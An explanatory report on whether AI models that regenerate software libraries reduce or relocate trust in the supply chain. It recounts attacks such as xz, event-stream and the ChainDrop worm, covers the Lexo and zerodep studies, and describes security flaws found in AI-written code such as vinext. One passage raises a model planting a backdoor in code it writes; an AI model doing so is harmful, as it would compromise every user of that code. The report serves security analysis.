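# Does code regenerated by AI models reduce or relocate trust in the software supply chain?

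## What a software dependency asks its user to trust

A software supply chain consists of the people who write a program's parts, the machines that assemble them and the services that deliver the result to the person who runs it. A developer who needs to compress a file or parse a date usually uses a library, which is code that someone else wrote for that job. The library is then a dependency, meaning an outside component that the program needs. Russ Cox observes in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that almost all closed source programs use open source components, so a company that keeps its own code secret usually still ships code written by strangers.

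AI models can now regenerate many of these libraries on demand, meaning they write a new, working implementation to use in place of the original. This removes the library's authors and publishers from the supply chain and adds the model, its training data and the company that provides the model. It is hard to judge whether users then have to trust less, or just trust someone else, without knowing what an ordinary dependency already requires them to trust.

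### Packages, registries and maintainers

Developers publish libraries as packages, which are bundles of code with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages they need. They publish them to a registry, a public server from which anyone can download them. JavaScript's main registry is npm, and Python's is PyPI. A single install command fetches the package the developer asked for, the packages it needs, and whatever those need in turn. Packages fetched only because another package needs them are called transitive dependencies. An npm package can also include scripts that run on the developer's machine during installation, before the program itself starts.

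Even a fairly small program can have many dependencies. Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language for more than a decade, looked at kubelet, a utility within Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Kubelet depends on 1,581 packages from 137 modules, many of them from outside the Kubernetes project.

Each package has one or a few maintainers, who decide which changes go in and who can publish new versions. Many work unpaid. In 2014 OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web's secure traffic, had one full-time developer, a handful of volunteers and about $2,000 a year in donations. Users generally cannot find out how carefully a maintainer reviews changes, or who will have publishing rights next year. Users also depend on the computers and services used to build and distribute the code, since an attacker could alter it on any of them.

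Developers can partly protect themselves by pinning, which means fixing the exact version of each dependency, often along with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Go keeps a public database of these fingerprints for every version of every public module, so nobody between the code's host and the developer can swap a file undetected. But the database records whatever it receives the first time, so it guarantees that everyone gets the same code, not that the code is safe. A pinned program also keeps using the old version of a dependency after a fix is released, until someone updates the pin.

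Repairs depend on security advisories, which are public notices of which versions of a package have a problem and which version fixes it. A typical entry, GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), lists every version of a JavaScript web package from 1.167.68 up to, but not including, 1.167.72 as affected, and 1.167.72 as the version to upgrade to. Scanning tools compare such entries with a program's software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of its components. The comparison works because thousands of programs contain the same component under the same name and version number. Without an inventory, this work is slow. When researchers found a serious flaw in the Java logging library Log4j in 2021, most companies needed weeks or months to find and update the programs that contained it.

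### Attacks and accidental flaws

Cox distinguishes deliberate attacks from accidental vulnerabilities such as the one in Log4j. He defines an open source software supply chain attack as "the insertion of nefarious open source code into trusted software before delivery", adapting a definition by the journalist Kim Zetter. An open source supply chain vulnerability is an exploitable weakness that entered trusted software through somebody else's open source component. His definition of an attack is limited to open source code only because that is his subject. He also counts it as a supply chain attack when intruders altered the source code of Juniper Networks' VPN products in 2012. In this report, "supply chain attack" means any malicious alteration of trusted software before it reaches its user.

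Accidental mistakes and deliberate sabotage need different remedies. OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw, which let outsiders read chunks of a server's memory, was an innocent coding mistake, and researchers estimated that an audit costing around $100,000 would have caught it. Safer programming languages prevent many mistakes of that kind. An attacker expects people to inspect the code and writes it to escape their notice. The usual result is a backdoor, deliberately hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its author chose. A 1974 US Air Force review of the Multics operating system described a backdoor that would open only on one very unlikely input. It also raised the possibility of hiding a backdoor in a compiler, and Ken Thompson soon built one.

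### Four failures

The best-known failure of a dependency happened because its author withdrew it, not because it contained malicious code. In March 2016 Azer Koçulu, the author of 273 npm packages, got into a dispute with the company Kik over the name of one of them. During the dispute he withdrew left-pad, eleven lines of code that pad a piece of text on its left side. Many projects relied on it "directly or indirectly", as npm put it. Hundreds of builds a minute began to fail, according to InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016), and the breakage reached major projects such as Babel and React Native. Any of the affected developers could have written the missing lines, but their builds depended on a stranger continuing to publish them.

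Event-stream, a JavaScript package for handling flows of data, was compromised after a change of maintainer. In 2018 someone asked its author whether he wanted a successor, and he agreed. The new maintainer, under the name "right9ctrl", released a version that September with one additional dependency, flatmap-stream. The attacker had put the harmful code only in flatmap-stream's npm package, so reading its public source code would not have revealed the problem. npm did not require the two to match, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. The hidden code targeted users of the Copay bitcoin wallet. Researchers have since used flatmap-stream as a test case for regeneration.

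The attack on xz took far longer. Lasse Collin had maintained this compression software without pay since 2005. In late 2021 an account named "Jia Tan" began sending him small, useful improvements. In mid-2022 other accounts, which Cox attributes to the same attacker, started complaining about slow releases and urging Collin to hand over to someone with more time. He gradually did. Jia Tan made honest contributions for more than a year and then, in early 2024, released versions with a backdoor. The backdoor targeted the ssh server, a separate program through which administrators log in to Linux machines. Debian had modified that server to use another library, which in turn loaded xz's, so the server depended on xz even though its developers had not chosen it.

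In March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that ssh was using more processor time than it should on his Debian system. He investigated and found the xz backdoor. If he hadn't, it would have been running in sensitive places worldwide within a few months. Cox estimates that the attack probably cost less than a million dollars for two years of a competent engineer's time, plus perhaps another million for the exploit, and that success would have been worth many times that.

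Since then, attackers have automated the process. A registry worm is malicious code that steals publishing credentials from developers who install it and uses them to infect more packages. The ChainDrop worm began on 4 August 2026, when attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with around 127 million weekly downloads. The next day, Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported more than 430 infected packages. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives a count of over 1,300, but this is a count of individual versions, and one package can have several. The worm was still spreading in October, when Daws (2026), in *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*, described another infected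 package.

The first packages infected in the ChainDrop attack carried valid signed provenance, a record of the source repository and build system from which a package came. Provenance can expose an impostor package. When attackers compromised the popular package axios in March 2026, the missing provenance revealed the attack, according to the security company StepSecurity. But the ChainDrop attackers put their code into the real repository, and the project's own release process built and signed it. OSV's advisory for the first infected version, *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), states that "provenance attests build integrity, not source integrity".

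Whether stricter provenance would have helped depends on where the attacker gets in. In May 2026 a related worm had entered through the automated release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript web libraries, without changing the project's source code. It published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, again with valid provenance. SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance standard that npm uses, explains that npm's version meets the standard's second level, which ties a package to its source and build system. The third level also requires that one build cannot tamper with another, which would have blocked the TanStack attacker's route. It would not have stopped the start of ChainDrop, because even a perfectly isolated build turns malicious source code into a malicious package. That case calls for evidence about the source itself, such as proof that a second person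 reviewed each change.

### Language models and coding agents

Regenerating code with an AI model introduces a different kind of supplier. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than chosen individually by a person. In training, an automated process runs the model over an enormous amount of text, including much public source code, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next piece better. Later stages adjust the weights to favor answers that people or automated tests judge to be good. The material used in all these stages is the model's training data.

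A coding agent is a model connected to software that lets it open files, edit them and run commands. The software returns the results to the model, so it can write a library, test it and revise it when tests fail. A person can read the source code this produces, but can't read the model's weights in the same way. Most users also reach the strongest models through a provider's servers, so they rely on the provider to run the model it says it runs.

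### Reduced trust and relocated trust

Regeneration reduces trust if fewer parties can cause undetected harm, or if their work becomes easier to check. It relocates trust if another party replaces those who left. Both can happen at once, as provenance shows on a small scale. To reach the third level on GitHub, developers must use a shared release procedure instead of writing their own. Each developer therefore loses some power to corrupt a build, and whoever controls the shared procedure gains it. According to SLSA, the attack surface narrows but "the trust root moves rather than disappears".

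Determining whether regeneration reduces trust or relocates it requires comparing four things before and after: how many parties the user trusts, how far one compromise reaches, how visible that compromise is, and what it takes to repair.

The number of parties a user trusts can differ from the number of packages they use. For example, one person controlled both keyv and the related cacheable family, so a single stolen account gave access to all of those packages. If a user had regenerated one of them and kept the rest, they would still have been trusting the same maintainer.

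A package's download count does not reliably show how far a compromise reaches. Event-stream averaged about two million downloads a week, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, but its payload was meant for one app. A compromise can also stop partway. Grafana Labs, a software company, was among those the TanStack attack reached. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage was limited to its GitHub environment, with no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

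The cases differ greatly in how quickly people noticed the problem. Left-pad's absence was obvious at once. Outsiders spotted the TanStack packages within roughly 20 minutes, but InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports TanStack's admission that the attack could have lasted far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. According to the security company Snyk, flatmap-stream went unnoticed for two and a half months, until a user wondered about an odd-looking dependency. Detection has depended partly on luck, and the record includes only attacks that somebody found. Cox says the xz attack seems to be the first major one on the open source supply chain, and suspects that people were either extremely lucky to catch it within weeks or have missed others.

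A user can normally fix an accidental flaw by installing the corrected version. After ChainDrop, upgrading was not enough, because the malware had already run. According to OSV's entry, users should treat any computer that installed the package as fully compromised and replace every password and key stored on it, and removing the package may not remove everything it left behind. In both cases, the user first has to learn that something is wrong, and for a shared library they learn it from an advisory that identifies the library.

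## How a model regenerates a library, and what leaves the supply chain

Another program that did the same job and nothing else would have worked just as well for people who installed flatmap-stream for its advertised purpose. *Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, also called Lexo, that produces such programs automatically by having a language model write a replacement for the original package, or reference library. The system aims to leave out malicious code without trying to detect it. A stealthy attacker needs the package to keep working, since users would notice a broken one, so the malicious code does its damage through side effects, by reading files or contacting a server. A replacement built only from the outputs the package returns should therefore do the job without the damage.

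### Rebuilding a function from its behaviour

Lexo works on one function at a time. A language model reads the function's source code and writes inputs for it, some typical and some awkward, such as empty or malformed values. Lexo then runs the original function on each input in an isolated environment, because the package might attack the machine it runs on. It records each input with its output, including any error messages, as an input-output pair. For a function that adds two numbers, one pair might be the inputs 3 and 4 and the output 7.

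Lexo also measures code coverage, the share of the original code that runs on these inputs. If coverage is below 100%, the model writes more inputs, for up to three rounds. Lexo then continues with the pairs it has, since malicious code that runs only under special conditions may never run during a test.

The model writes the new version from the input-output pairs and the package's published name, without access to the original source. It first sketches an algorithm in plain language and then turns the sketch into code. Lexo runs this code on every recorded input and compares the results with the recorded outputs. If any differ, Lexo gives the model the failing examples, and the model revises its code. After three unsuccessful revisions, Lexo discards the code and reports a failure. A version that reproduces all the pairs must also pass all of the package developers' own tests, if there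 are any.

For the flatmap-stream case, Lamprou and colleagues used a re-creation of the malicious package. Three rounds of writing inputs produced 13 input-output pairs, which covered 74% of the code. The malicious part did not run because it activates only inside the Copay wallet and under further conditions. The regenerated version reproduced all 13 pairs and passed 5 of 5 tests from event-stream's test suite. The researchers read the new code and found nothing malicious. Using the model cost about ten cents.

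The attack did not reach the new version because its conditions were not met while Lexo was recording. Even if they had been, input-output pairs cannot record the theft of a password or a message sent to a server. But Lexo cannot distinguish an attack that never ran from a useful feature that the inputs missed. Both disappear from the new version, and only the developers' tests might show that a feature is missing.

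### How often regeneration works

Lamprou and colleagues tried Lexo on 147 harmless packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the Ruby registry), using four models to write the code.

| Model | Matched all pairs and passed developers' tests | Matched all pairs, failed developers' tests | Did not match all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 15 | 129 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 14 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 43 | 45 |
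| GPT-5 mini | 86 | 18 | 43 |

GPT-4o matched the pairs in 102 cases and GPT-5 mini in 104, but 43 of GPT-4o's matching versions failed the developers' tests, compared with 18 of GPT-5 mini's. The pairs describe only part of what a library does, and GPT-5 mini, the stronger model, filled in the rest correctly more often. Without the developers' tests, its 18 faulty versions would have counted as successes. So the method still depends on work by the maintainers it is supposed to replace, at least for packages whose behaviour is hard to capture in a few dozen examples.

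With GPT-5 mini, regeneration took about half an hour per package on average and cost less than ten cents. The new versions ran at almost the same speed as the originals, and 41 of them ran faster. Lamprou and colleagues read the new versions, checked them with an automated analysis tool, and found no new vulnerabilities. This is only limited reassurance, because small functions that never access files or the network offer little opportunity for the most serious kinds of vulnerability.

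The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When the model skipped the plain-language sketch, successes fell from 86 to 62. Without the input-output pairs, they fell to 27. Withholding the library's name made no difference, which suggests that the model was not simply recalling a familiar package. But a few examples of text with spaces added on the left could still be enough for it to recall left-pad.

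The security test used ten libraries, some from real incidents and some that the researchers had built. The malicious release of ctx, a Python package, sent the user's environment variables, which often include passwords, to a remote server. The regenerated version kept the method that did this, but the method did nothing. Malicious releases of two Ruby packages, strong-password and passgen, fetched a script from a server and ran it, but their replacements did not. The replacement for left-pad passed all of the tests written by left-pad's developers. Anyone who had already made such a replacement when Koçulu withdrew the original in March 2016 would have been unaffected.

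Lexo removed the malicious behaviour in all ten cases, but that is a small sample, and every case was the kind of attack Lexo is meant to stop. It doesn't protect against a package that consistently returns wrong answers. If a currency converter always rounds in its author's favour, Lexo will record the rounding as correct behaviour and the model will reproduce it. Regeneration removes a wrong answer only if that answer depends on conditions that don't arise during recording.

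The range of suitable packages is also narrow. Lexo handles pure functions, whose results depend only on their inputs and which have no side effects, and usually only up to about 150 lines of code. It fails on packages that read the clock, open files or use the network. It also fails on functions that return other functions, because it can't check whether two functions are equivalent. Of the packages that attackers have compromised, flatmap-stream fits these limits, but Axios, which makes network requests, and xz, a full compression library, do not.

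An older system called Harp regenerates libraries without a language model. It searches for a program that behaves like the original, written in a small language designed for text processing. On Harp's own set of 17 packages, Harp regenerated 14 and Lexo regenerated 5. Harp handles only text processing, while Lexo covers many more kinds of function. But for simple text processing, someone who wants to stop relying on a maintainer may not have to trust a model instead.

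### Why the model does not see the original source

Lamprou and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the same malicious packages, showing each one to GPT-5 mini and telling it to write a clean version. This worked for several simple packages, including left-pad and string-compare, where the model copied the legitimate code and left out the rest. But in a text-padding package, the model kept a line that downloaded code from the internet, since harmless programs contain similar lines. Some packages hid their malicious part in a compiled file, which the model could not read and might copy across. The model also kept the malicious parts of two packages that the researchers had disguised to look like carefully written code. Lexo's versions contained none of this malicious code.

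GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably catch more. But attackers can also try harder to hide, so the result of such a search always depends on whether the model is better at finding attacks than the attacker is at hiding them. Lexo doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack, because the model that writes the new code never sees the old code.

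The separation has gaps. The model that writes the test inputs reads the original source, so Lexo deletes any comments that come with those inputs, in case they describe the malicious code. The model that regenerates the library was very probably trained on many popular packages. Hiding the source keeps a newly inserted attack away from that model, but doesn't remove what it learned in training.

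### Forty-four Python modules

In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) regenerated much larger libraries, with people closely involved. Their collection, zerodep, contains 44 single-file Python modules that use only the standard library, the code that comes with Python. Most replace a popular package, such as PyYAML for reading configuration files or httpx for making web requests.

Lexo infers what a library should do by running it. In zerodep, a developer first writes a specification of the module's functions, how they should behave, which errors they report and what the module leaves out. One model session writes the code. Another writes tests from the specification without seeing the code, so the code and tests are less likely to share a misunderstanding. The developers also use differential testing, which means giving the new module and the reference library the same inputs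 and comparing the results. The model gets a limited number of attempts to fix what fails, and a person reviews the result before release.

The amount of human help depended on the size of the module.

| | Simple (under 200 lines) | Medium (200–800 lines) | Subsystem (over 800 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| Typical rounds of model work | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–10 or more |
| Person had to design the structure | Rarely | Sometimes | Always |
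| Typical time | About 10 minutes | About 20 minutes | Over an hour |

The review also had to be constrained. When reviewers saw only the changed code, they suggested improvements that made the modules behave less like the originals, and compatibility fell by 5.5 percentage points. Ding and Stevens then required every comment on behaviour to cite a clause of the specification. Reviewers made about a fifth as many comments, and compatibility stopped falling.

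All 44 modules passed the tests made for them. Results were mixed on a harder set of tests, which people had written separately and the models had not seen. The YAML module passed 67 of 67, and the module for reading settings files passed 53 of 56. The Markdown module, which turns lightly formatted text into web pages, passed 80 of 110. The retry module, which repeats a failed operation, passed 7 of 36, and filelock, which stops two programs from changing a file at once, passed none of 13.

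Ding and Stevens attribute the two lowest scores to gaps in the specifications. These did not specify the functions' names or how a program should pass values to them, and the models made different choices from the originals. In 33 of 40 modules, the separate tests used names that the specification did not include. A program written for the original would usually stop with an error at such a mismatch, so its developer would find out quickly. The faults behind the 30 failed Markdown tests are harder to notice, because the module accepts the text but produces different output.

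Speed is another limit. Many Python packages do their heaviest work in C extensions, which are compiled and run far faster than ordinary Python. Zerodep's module for PNG images is 7 to 45 times slower than the package it replaces, and its pure Python version of the AES cipher is 300 to 17,000 times slower. Where the original did not rely on compiled code, the new module was often faster because it left out layers the task did not need. Ding and Stevens avoided the AES slowdown by passing the work to the computer's installed copy of OpenSSL. That makes the module fast, but its users then depend on OpenSSL, the library that had the Heartbleed flaw, even though the module lists no dependencies.

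Models working without human editing had done much worse on Commit0, an earlier benchmark in which they rebuild Python libraries (Zhao et al., 2025). According to Ding and Stevens's summary of the results, models passed about 80% of the tests for small libraries, under 20% for medium ones and almost none for networking or cryptography. RepoZero, from 2026, extends the exercise to whole projects with many files. The Commit0 figures come from models that are now old, and developers have since used newer ones for far bigger jobs. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, rewrote it in Rust and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, according to Bun (2026). Cloudflare's vinext, a model-written alternative to the web framework Next.js, is another large example.

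Bun's maintainers still publish it after the rewrite. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there. Bun's users therefore rely on one company for both the runtime and the model that wrote much of it.

### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google had a different reason for replacing giflib, a C library for reading and writing GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the Rust rewrite as a way to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities, which arise when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. C relies on the programmer to prevent these errors, while Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause them. Giflib's code dates back to the days of MS-DOS, and its maintainers warn that a redesign would break "applications beyond counting".

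*谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) is the fullest account. Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, had the company's Gemini model rewrite about 3,000 lines of C in Rust so that existing programs could use the new version without changes. The engineers had to correct how the new code managed memory, especially where it exchanged data with C programs. They then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions and checked that the images matched bit for bit. They also spent six days fuzzing, or running code on automatically varied inputs, and completed 200 million runs.

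The comparison revealed two problems in the original C code. One was a mishandled rare case in decompression. The other, introduced by an earlier patch to giflib, was an out-of-bounds write, where the program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Outside researchers later reported this second flaw as CVE-2026-26740, but it did not affect Google's production systems, which had already switched to the Rust version. Fedora, a Linux distribution, still shipped the C version. Moroney (2026) opened Fedora's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-26740 giflib*, on 18 March, and Fedora closed it with a corrected package on 30 May.

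This is strong evidence that regeneration can remove accidental flaws, including one that nobody had yet reported. But Google had unusual resources, with engineers who could repair the model's Rust and tens of millions of files to test it on. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also stresses that such translations need continuing human oversight. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on translating 2,653 C programs into Rust. The best model successfully translated 54% of them at first and 80% after repeated repairs, but some kinds of vulnerability survived the translation.

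After the switch, Google removed the sandboxes in which it had run the C decoder. A sandbox limits what a program can do to the rest of the system, whatever is wrong with the program. Rust's guarantees cover memory errors but would not stop a backdoor written in valid Rust. Removing the sandboxes reduced delays but made Google more dependent on the new code being correct.

It also relies on Rust itself. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reported memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, some of which could affect programs written entirely in the part of the language meant to be safe. Google has published its version as giflib-rs. Outsiders who adopt it depend on Google instead of giflib's maintainers.

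### Who leaves and who arrives

Lamprou and colleagues list the model and the runtime that executes the new code as part of Lexo's trusted computing base, meaning everything that must behave correctly for Lexo's security claim to hold. Strictly, the base also includes Lexo itself, which is about 1,300 lines of Python and uses DSPy, a third-party library for working with language models. The isolated environment in which the suspicious package runs must also keep it contained.

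Ding and Stevens use a different count, in which installing the 39 libraries that zerodep replaces brings in 88 different packages, including the libraries themselves. These packages contain 1.46 million lines of code and have 128 maintainer accounts on PyPI. Ding and Stevens put all three figures at zero for zerodep and write that it "collapses the trust boundary to the Python standard library alone". They do not count the models that helped write zerodep, mainly Claude and OpenAI's o-series.

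By the usual meaning of a trusted computing base, Lamprou and colleagues are right to include the model. The claim that a generated module is safe depends on the model not having put a flaw or a backdoor into it, or on someone having caught it. There is some case for leaving models out, because a model has no further influence once the code is written. A maintainer can publish a new version tomorrow that many users will install, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can change a generated file after a developer has copied it into a project. However, the model can affect the file again whenever a developer uses it to make changes.

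The count also omits the zerodep project. Its command-line tool copies modules from the shared collection and can later fetch newer versions. Users who get their modules this way trust whoever controls that collection, much as they trusted the maintainers of the originals. They avoid this only by generating the modules themselves, or by reading the files and no longer taking updates.

Across the whole collection, regeneration removes 88 packages and 128 accounts from the supply chain. It adds two model providers and, for those who download from it, the zerodep project. Python's own developers remain. By this count, regeneration removes far more parties than it adds, but the count excludes the people who wrote the models' training data. Nobody has a list of them, and they very probably include many of the removed maintainers.

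Much also depends on whether the developer already uses a model to write code. A team that writes its own application with Claude already has to trust Anthropic, so regenerating libraries with the same model removes their maintainers from the supply chain without adding a provider. If a team writes all its code by hand, regeneration adds the model's provider to the chain.

### One module under the four-part test

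Zerodep's validate module replaces pydantic, a package that checks whether incoming data has the expected form. Installing pydantic brings in five packages with 14 maintainer accounts and takes up 9.1 megabytes. Validate is a single 41-kilobyte file and leaves out some of pydantic's less common checks.

A complete switch reduces the number of parties the user must trust, replacing the 14 accounts with a model provider and perhaps the zerodep project. But if any other package in the program needs pydantic, the installer will still fetch it. The program then contains both pydantic and its regenerated replacement, and the user must trust the new parties as well as the 14 accounts.

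A malicious release of pydantic could reach everyone who installs it. Tampering with one project's copy of validate affects only that project, but tampering with the shared collection could affect other projects too. A fault in the model could reach further still, because the same model writes many libraries for many users.

One person can read a 41-kilobyte file in full, but few users would try to read pydantic and everything it installs. Pydantic, however, has many more users who might notice something strange, as Freund did when he caught the xz backdoor while running the same software as many other people. If a module exists in only one project, the people in that project have to check it themselves.

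Repairs are harder to arrange. Developers can't tell from an advisory for a flaw in pydantic whether their own copy of validate has the same flaw. Those who took the module from zerodep can check there for an update, but those who generated a private version have to find and fix the flaw without that help.

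## Security flaws in code that models write

The evaluations of Lexo and zerodep mainly checked whether the regenerated code did the same job as the original. Code can pass that kind of test and still let an attacker read private data or bypass a login check, because ordinary use never triggers the flaw. The best-documented case is vinext, Cloudflare's model-written alternative to Next.js, which outside security researchers began examining within days of its release.

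### How Cloudflare built vinext

A web framework handles a website's routine work, such as matching each address to a page, building that page and storing results for reuse. Next.js is the most popular framework for React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. Vercel develops Next.js and sells hosting for sites that use it. Cloudflare also sells hosting, on a platform called Workers, but Next.js was awkward to run there because it relies on its own build tools. Cloudflare had helped develop software that converted Next.js's output for other platforms, but new versions of Next.js kept breaking it.

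In February 2026 Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, tried having a model write a replacement for Next.js. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave Claude one task at a time. The model wrote the code and its tests. Faulkner merged the code if the tests passed. Otherwise, the model got the error messages and tried again. Other agents reviewed the changes and responded to the reviews. Faulkner made the design decisions and regularly had to correct the model when it got Next.js's behavior wrong.

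The work took under a week and more than 800 sessions, and the model cost about $1,100. By then vinext covered 94% of the Next.js API, the set of functions and settings that a developer's code can use. It had over 1,700 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 380 tests that operate a whole site through a browser. Some of these tests came directly from Next.js's test suite. Faulkner thinks the project worked only because Next.js had thorough documentation and tests, an existing build tool handled many of the hard parts, and models had recently become good enough. He called vinext experimental and advised caution, although a US government team was already running it on a beta version of CIO.gov.

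Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, soon announced that Vercel had found and reported seven vulnerabilities in vinext. Vercel rated two critical, two high, two medium and one low. Hacktron, a security company, ran its automated scanner on vinext overnight and got 45 findings. Pedhapati and Jaiswal's *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext* lists the 24 that Hacktron validated by hand, four of them critical. The two totals can't be added together because Vercel had found some of the same flaws and many of Hacktron's 24 share a cause.

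Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and Hacktron sells security scanning, so both had a reason to publicise what they found. But the flaws were real enough for Cloudflare to fix them.

### Why the tests missed them

The worst flaw could give one visitor another visitor's data. While one request waits for a database, a server works on others, so the framework has to keep each visitor's data separate. The model chose a simple method that depended on a function Workers does not offer. Without that function, vinext put the data for every request in one shared place, where a new request could overwrite the login details of one still in progress. This happened by default on the platform Cloudflare had built vinext for. All the tests passed because they sent only one request at a time.

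Another flaw involved the cache, where a framework stores results to reuse them. Vinext labelled each stored result with the address, type and content of the request, but left out the part of the request that identifies the user. If two people requested their own profiles at the same address, the second could receive the first one's profile. Next.js avoids this by keeping results out of the shared cache when a request carries login information. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, that rule came from incidents on live sites and isn't in the documentation or the tests, so a model that followed both perfectly would still have left it out.

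In other cases, parts of vinext interpreted the same web address differently. The code that checked logins could treat a request as one for a public page, while the code that served pages delivered a private one. Next.js decodes an address once and passes the result to every stage, whereas vinext had five separate entry points. Each piece of the model's code was correct by itself, so testing each piece separately would not have revealed the problem.

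The code-review company cubic found a flaw in Cloudflare's vinext that an existing test might have exposed. Developers using Next.js can put a login check in a file that runs before each request, and they can write that file in several accepted ways. When vinext built the live version of a site, it left out files written in one of these ways, so the login check worked during development but silently disappeared from the live site. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) traces the mistake to how Cloudflare chose its tests. Cloudflare went through vinext's features and copied Next.js tests for each one. Next.js also had tests for files of this kind with missing parts, but Cloudflare did not copy them because other tests already covered the feature. After the discovery, more than 365 directories of Next.js tests had to be checked to see what else was missing.

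Sanglé-Ferrière adds that Next.js 16 introduced this way of writing the file after the training cutoff of most models. This is only a partial explanation, because the agent could read the Next.js source code and sometimes did so to track down a bug.

### Security fixes that nobody wrote down

A model working from documentation and tests reproduces the behaviour they describe, but years of security fixes may exist only in the source code, as an extra condition or an unusually strict check whose purpose is no longer obvious. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, calls these fixes scars. Users don't notice them until a rewrite leaves them out.

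This happened to human programmers long before coding agents. PentesterLab gives the example of url-parse, a JavaScript package written as a smaller, simpler alternative to existing software for reading web addresses. It reached millions of downloads a week. Researchers then reported six vulnerabilities in under two years, each involving an odd form of address that the older software already handled safely. Rewrites now cost less. A team that spent a year replacing a framework would have had time to learn why the strange parts were there, but nobody has that time during a $1,100 rewrite.

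PentesterLab advises anyone who rewrites mature software to study the original's past advisories and turn each one into a test. This would recover many fixes, but not rules that the developers added after an incident without publishing an advisory. To find those, PentesterLab suggests comparing the two codebases and checking whether each difference affects security, which takes much more work.

Lexo's protection relies on hiding the original source from the model, which also hides undocumented security fixes. The loss is probably small for a function that pads text, which has few such fixes, but it could be serious for a web framework. A model given the source could keep the fixes, but it may also keep malicious code or an old mistake.

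### Flaws in human-written software

Pedhapati and Jaiswal write that first versions by human programmers are "just as fragile" as those by models and are nearly always easy targets in their audits. They give no figures, but url-parse is consistent with their claim.

Next.js and React had severe flaws of their own over the same period. In late 2025 researchers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in React that let outsiders run their own code on a server. Vercel paid more than $1 million to people who found ways to bypass its firewall's protection against React2Shell. Vercel's *Security Bulletins* lists two more flaws in React and Next.js from that December. In August 2026 Vercel (2026) described two critical vulnerabilities in Next.js that could each let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. One came from libheif, an image library that Next.js depends on, and the other affected only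 servers running Windows.

Next.js published 6 security advisories in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 17 November (Next.js, 2026). Its developers attribute the increase mainly to AI, which has made old bugs much easier to find. Of the 2026 vulnerabilities, 70% were in code at least a year old, and 43% were in code at least three years old.

These totals can't show whether Next.js or vinext is safer, because Next.js has a bug bounty program and far more people looking for flaws, while the first audits of vinext lasted a few days at most. The totals do weaken the argument that old code should be left alone because years of use have already exposed its problems. Many serious bugs remained after those years, and a regenerated version may not have them.

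In May 2026 the developers of React and Next.js disclosed twelve vulnerabilities, six of them high severity. According to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities*, the latest release of vinext had none of them. It lacked some of the affected features, and it stripped incoming requests of certain internal information that Next.js accepted. This is Cloudflare's assessment of its own product, but the reasons are specific enough for others to check. Vinext still uses React, so Cloudflare made vinext's setup command require a patched version of React.

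Making vinext ready for general use took far longer than the first week. The first beta came about 20 weeks after the launch (*Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1*). During the beta, Cloudflare began recommending vinext as the default way to run Next.js applications on Workers. Version 1.0 followed on 28 September, more than seven months after the first line of code. Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) describes that version as production-ready and mentions a new automated testing pipeline.

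### Measured flaw rates

A single project can't provide a reliable flaw rate because nobody knows how many flaws are still in it. Benchmarks give a better estimate by testing models on tasks with known security risks and then attacking the code they write.

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the code from GitHub's Copilot was vulnerable in situations they had chosen as risky. This is the most quoted early figure, but it is now mostly of historical interest because Copilot was then completing short passages of code. BaxBench, from 2025, asked models to write complete web services and tested the services with attacks designed by experts. It has 392 tasks in six programming languages, according to the survey of earlier work in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

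*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on large existing projects. Vibe coding means telling an agent what the software should do and accepting the result with little review. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that gave no security guidance. They then ran separate tests for whether the new code worked and whether it contained the original vulnerability.

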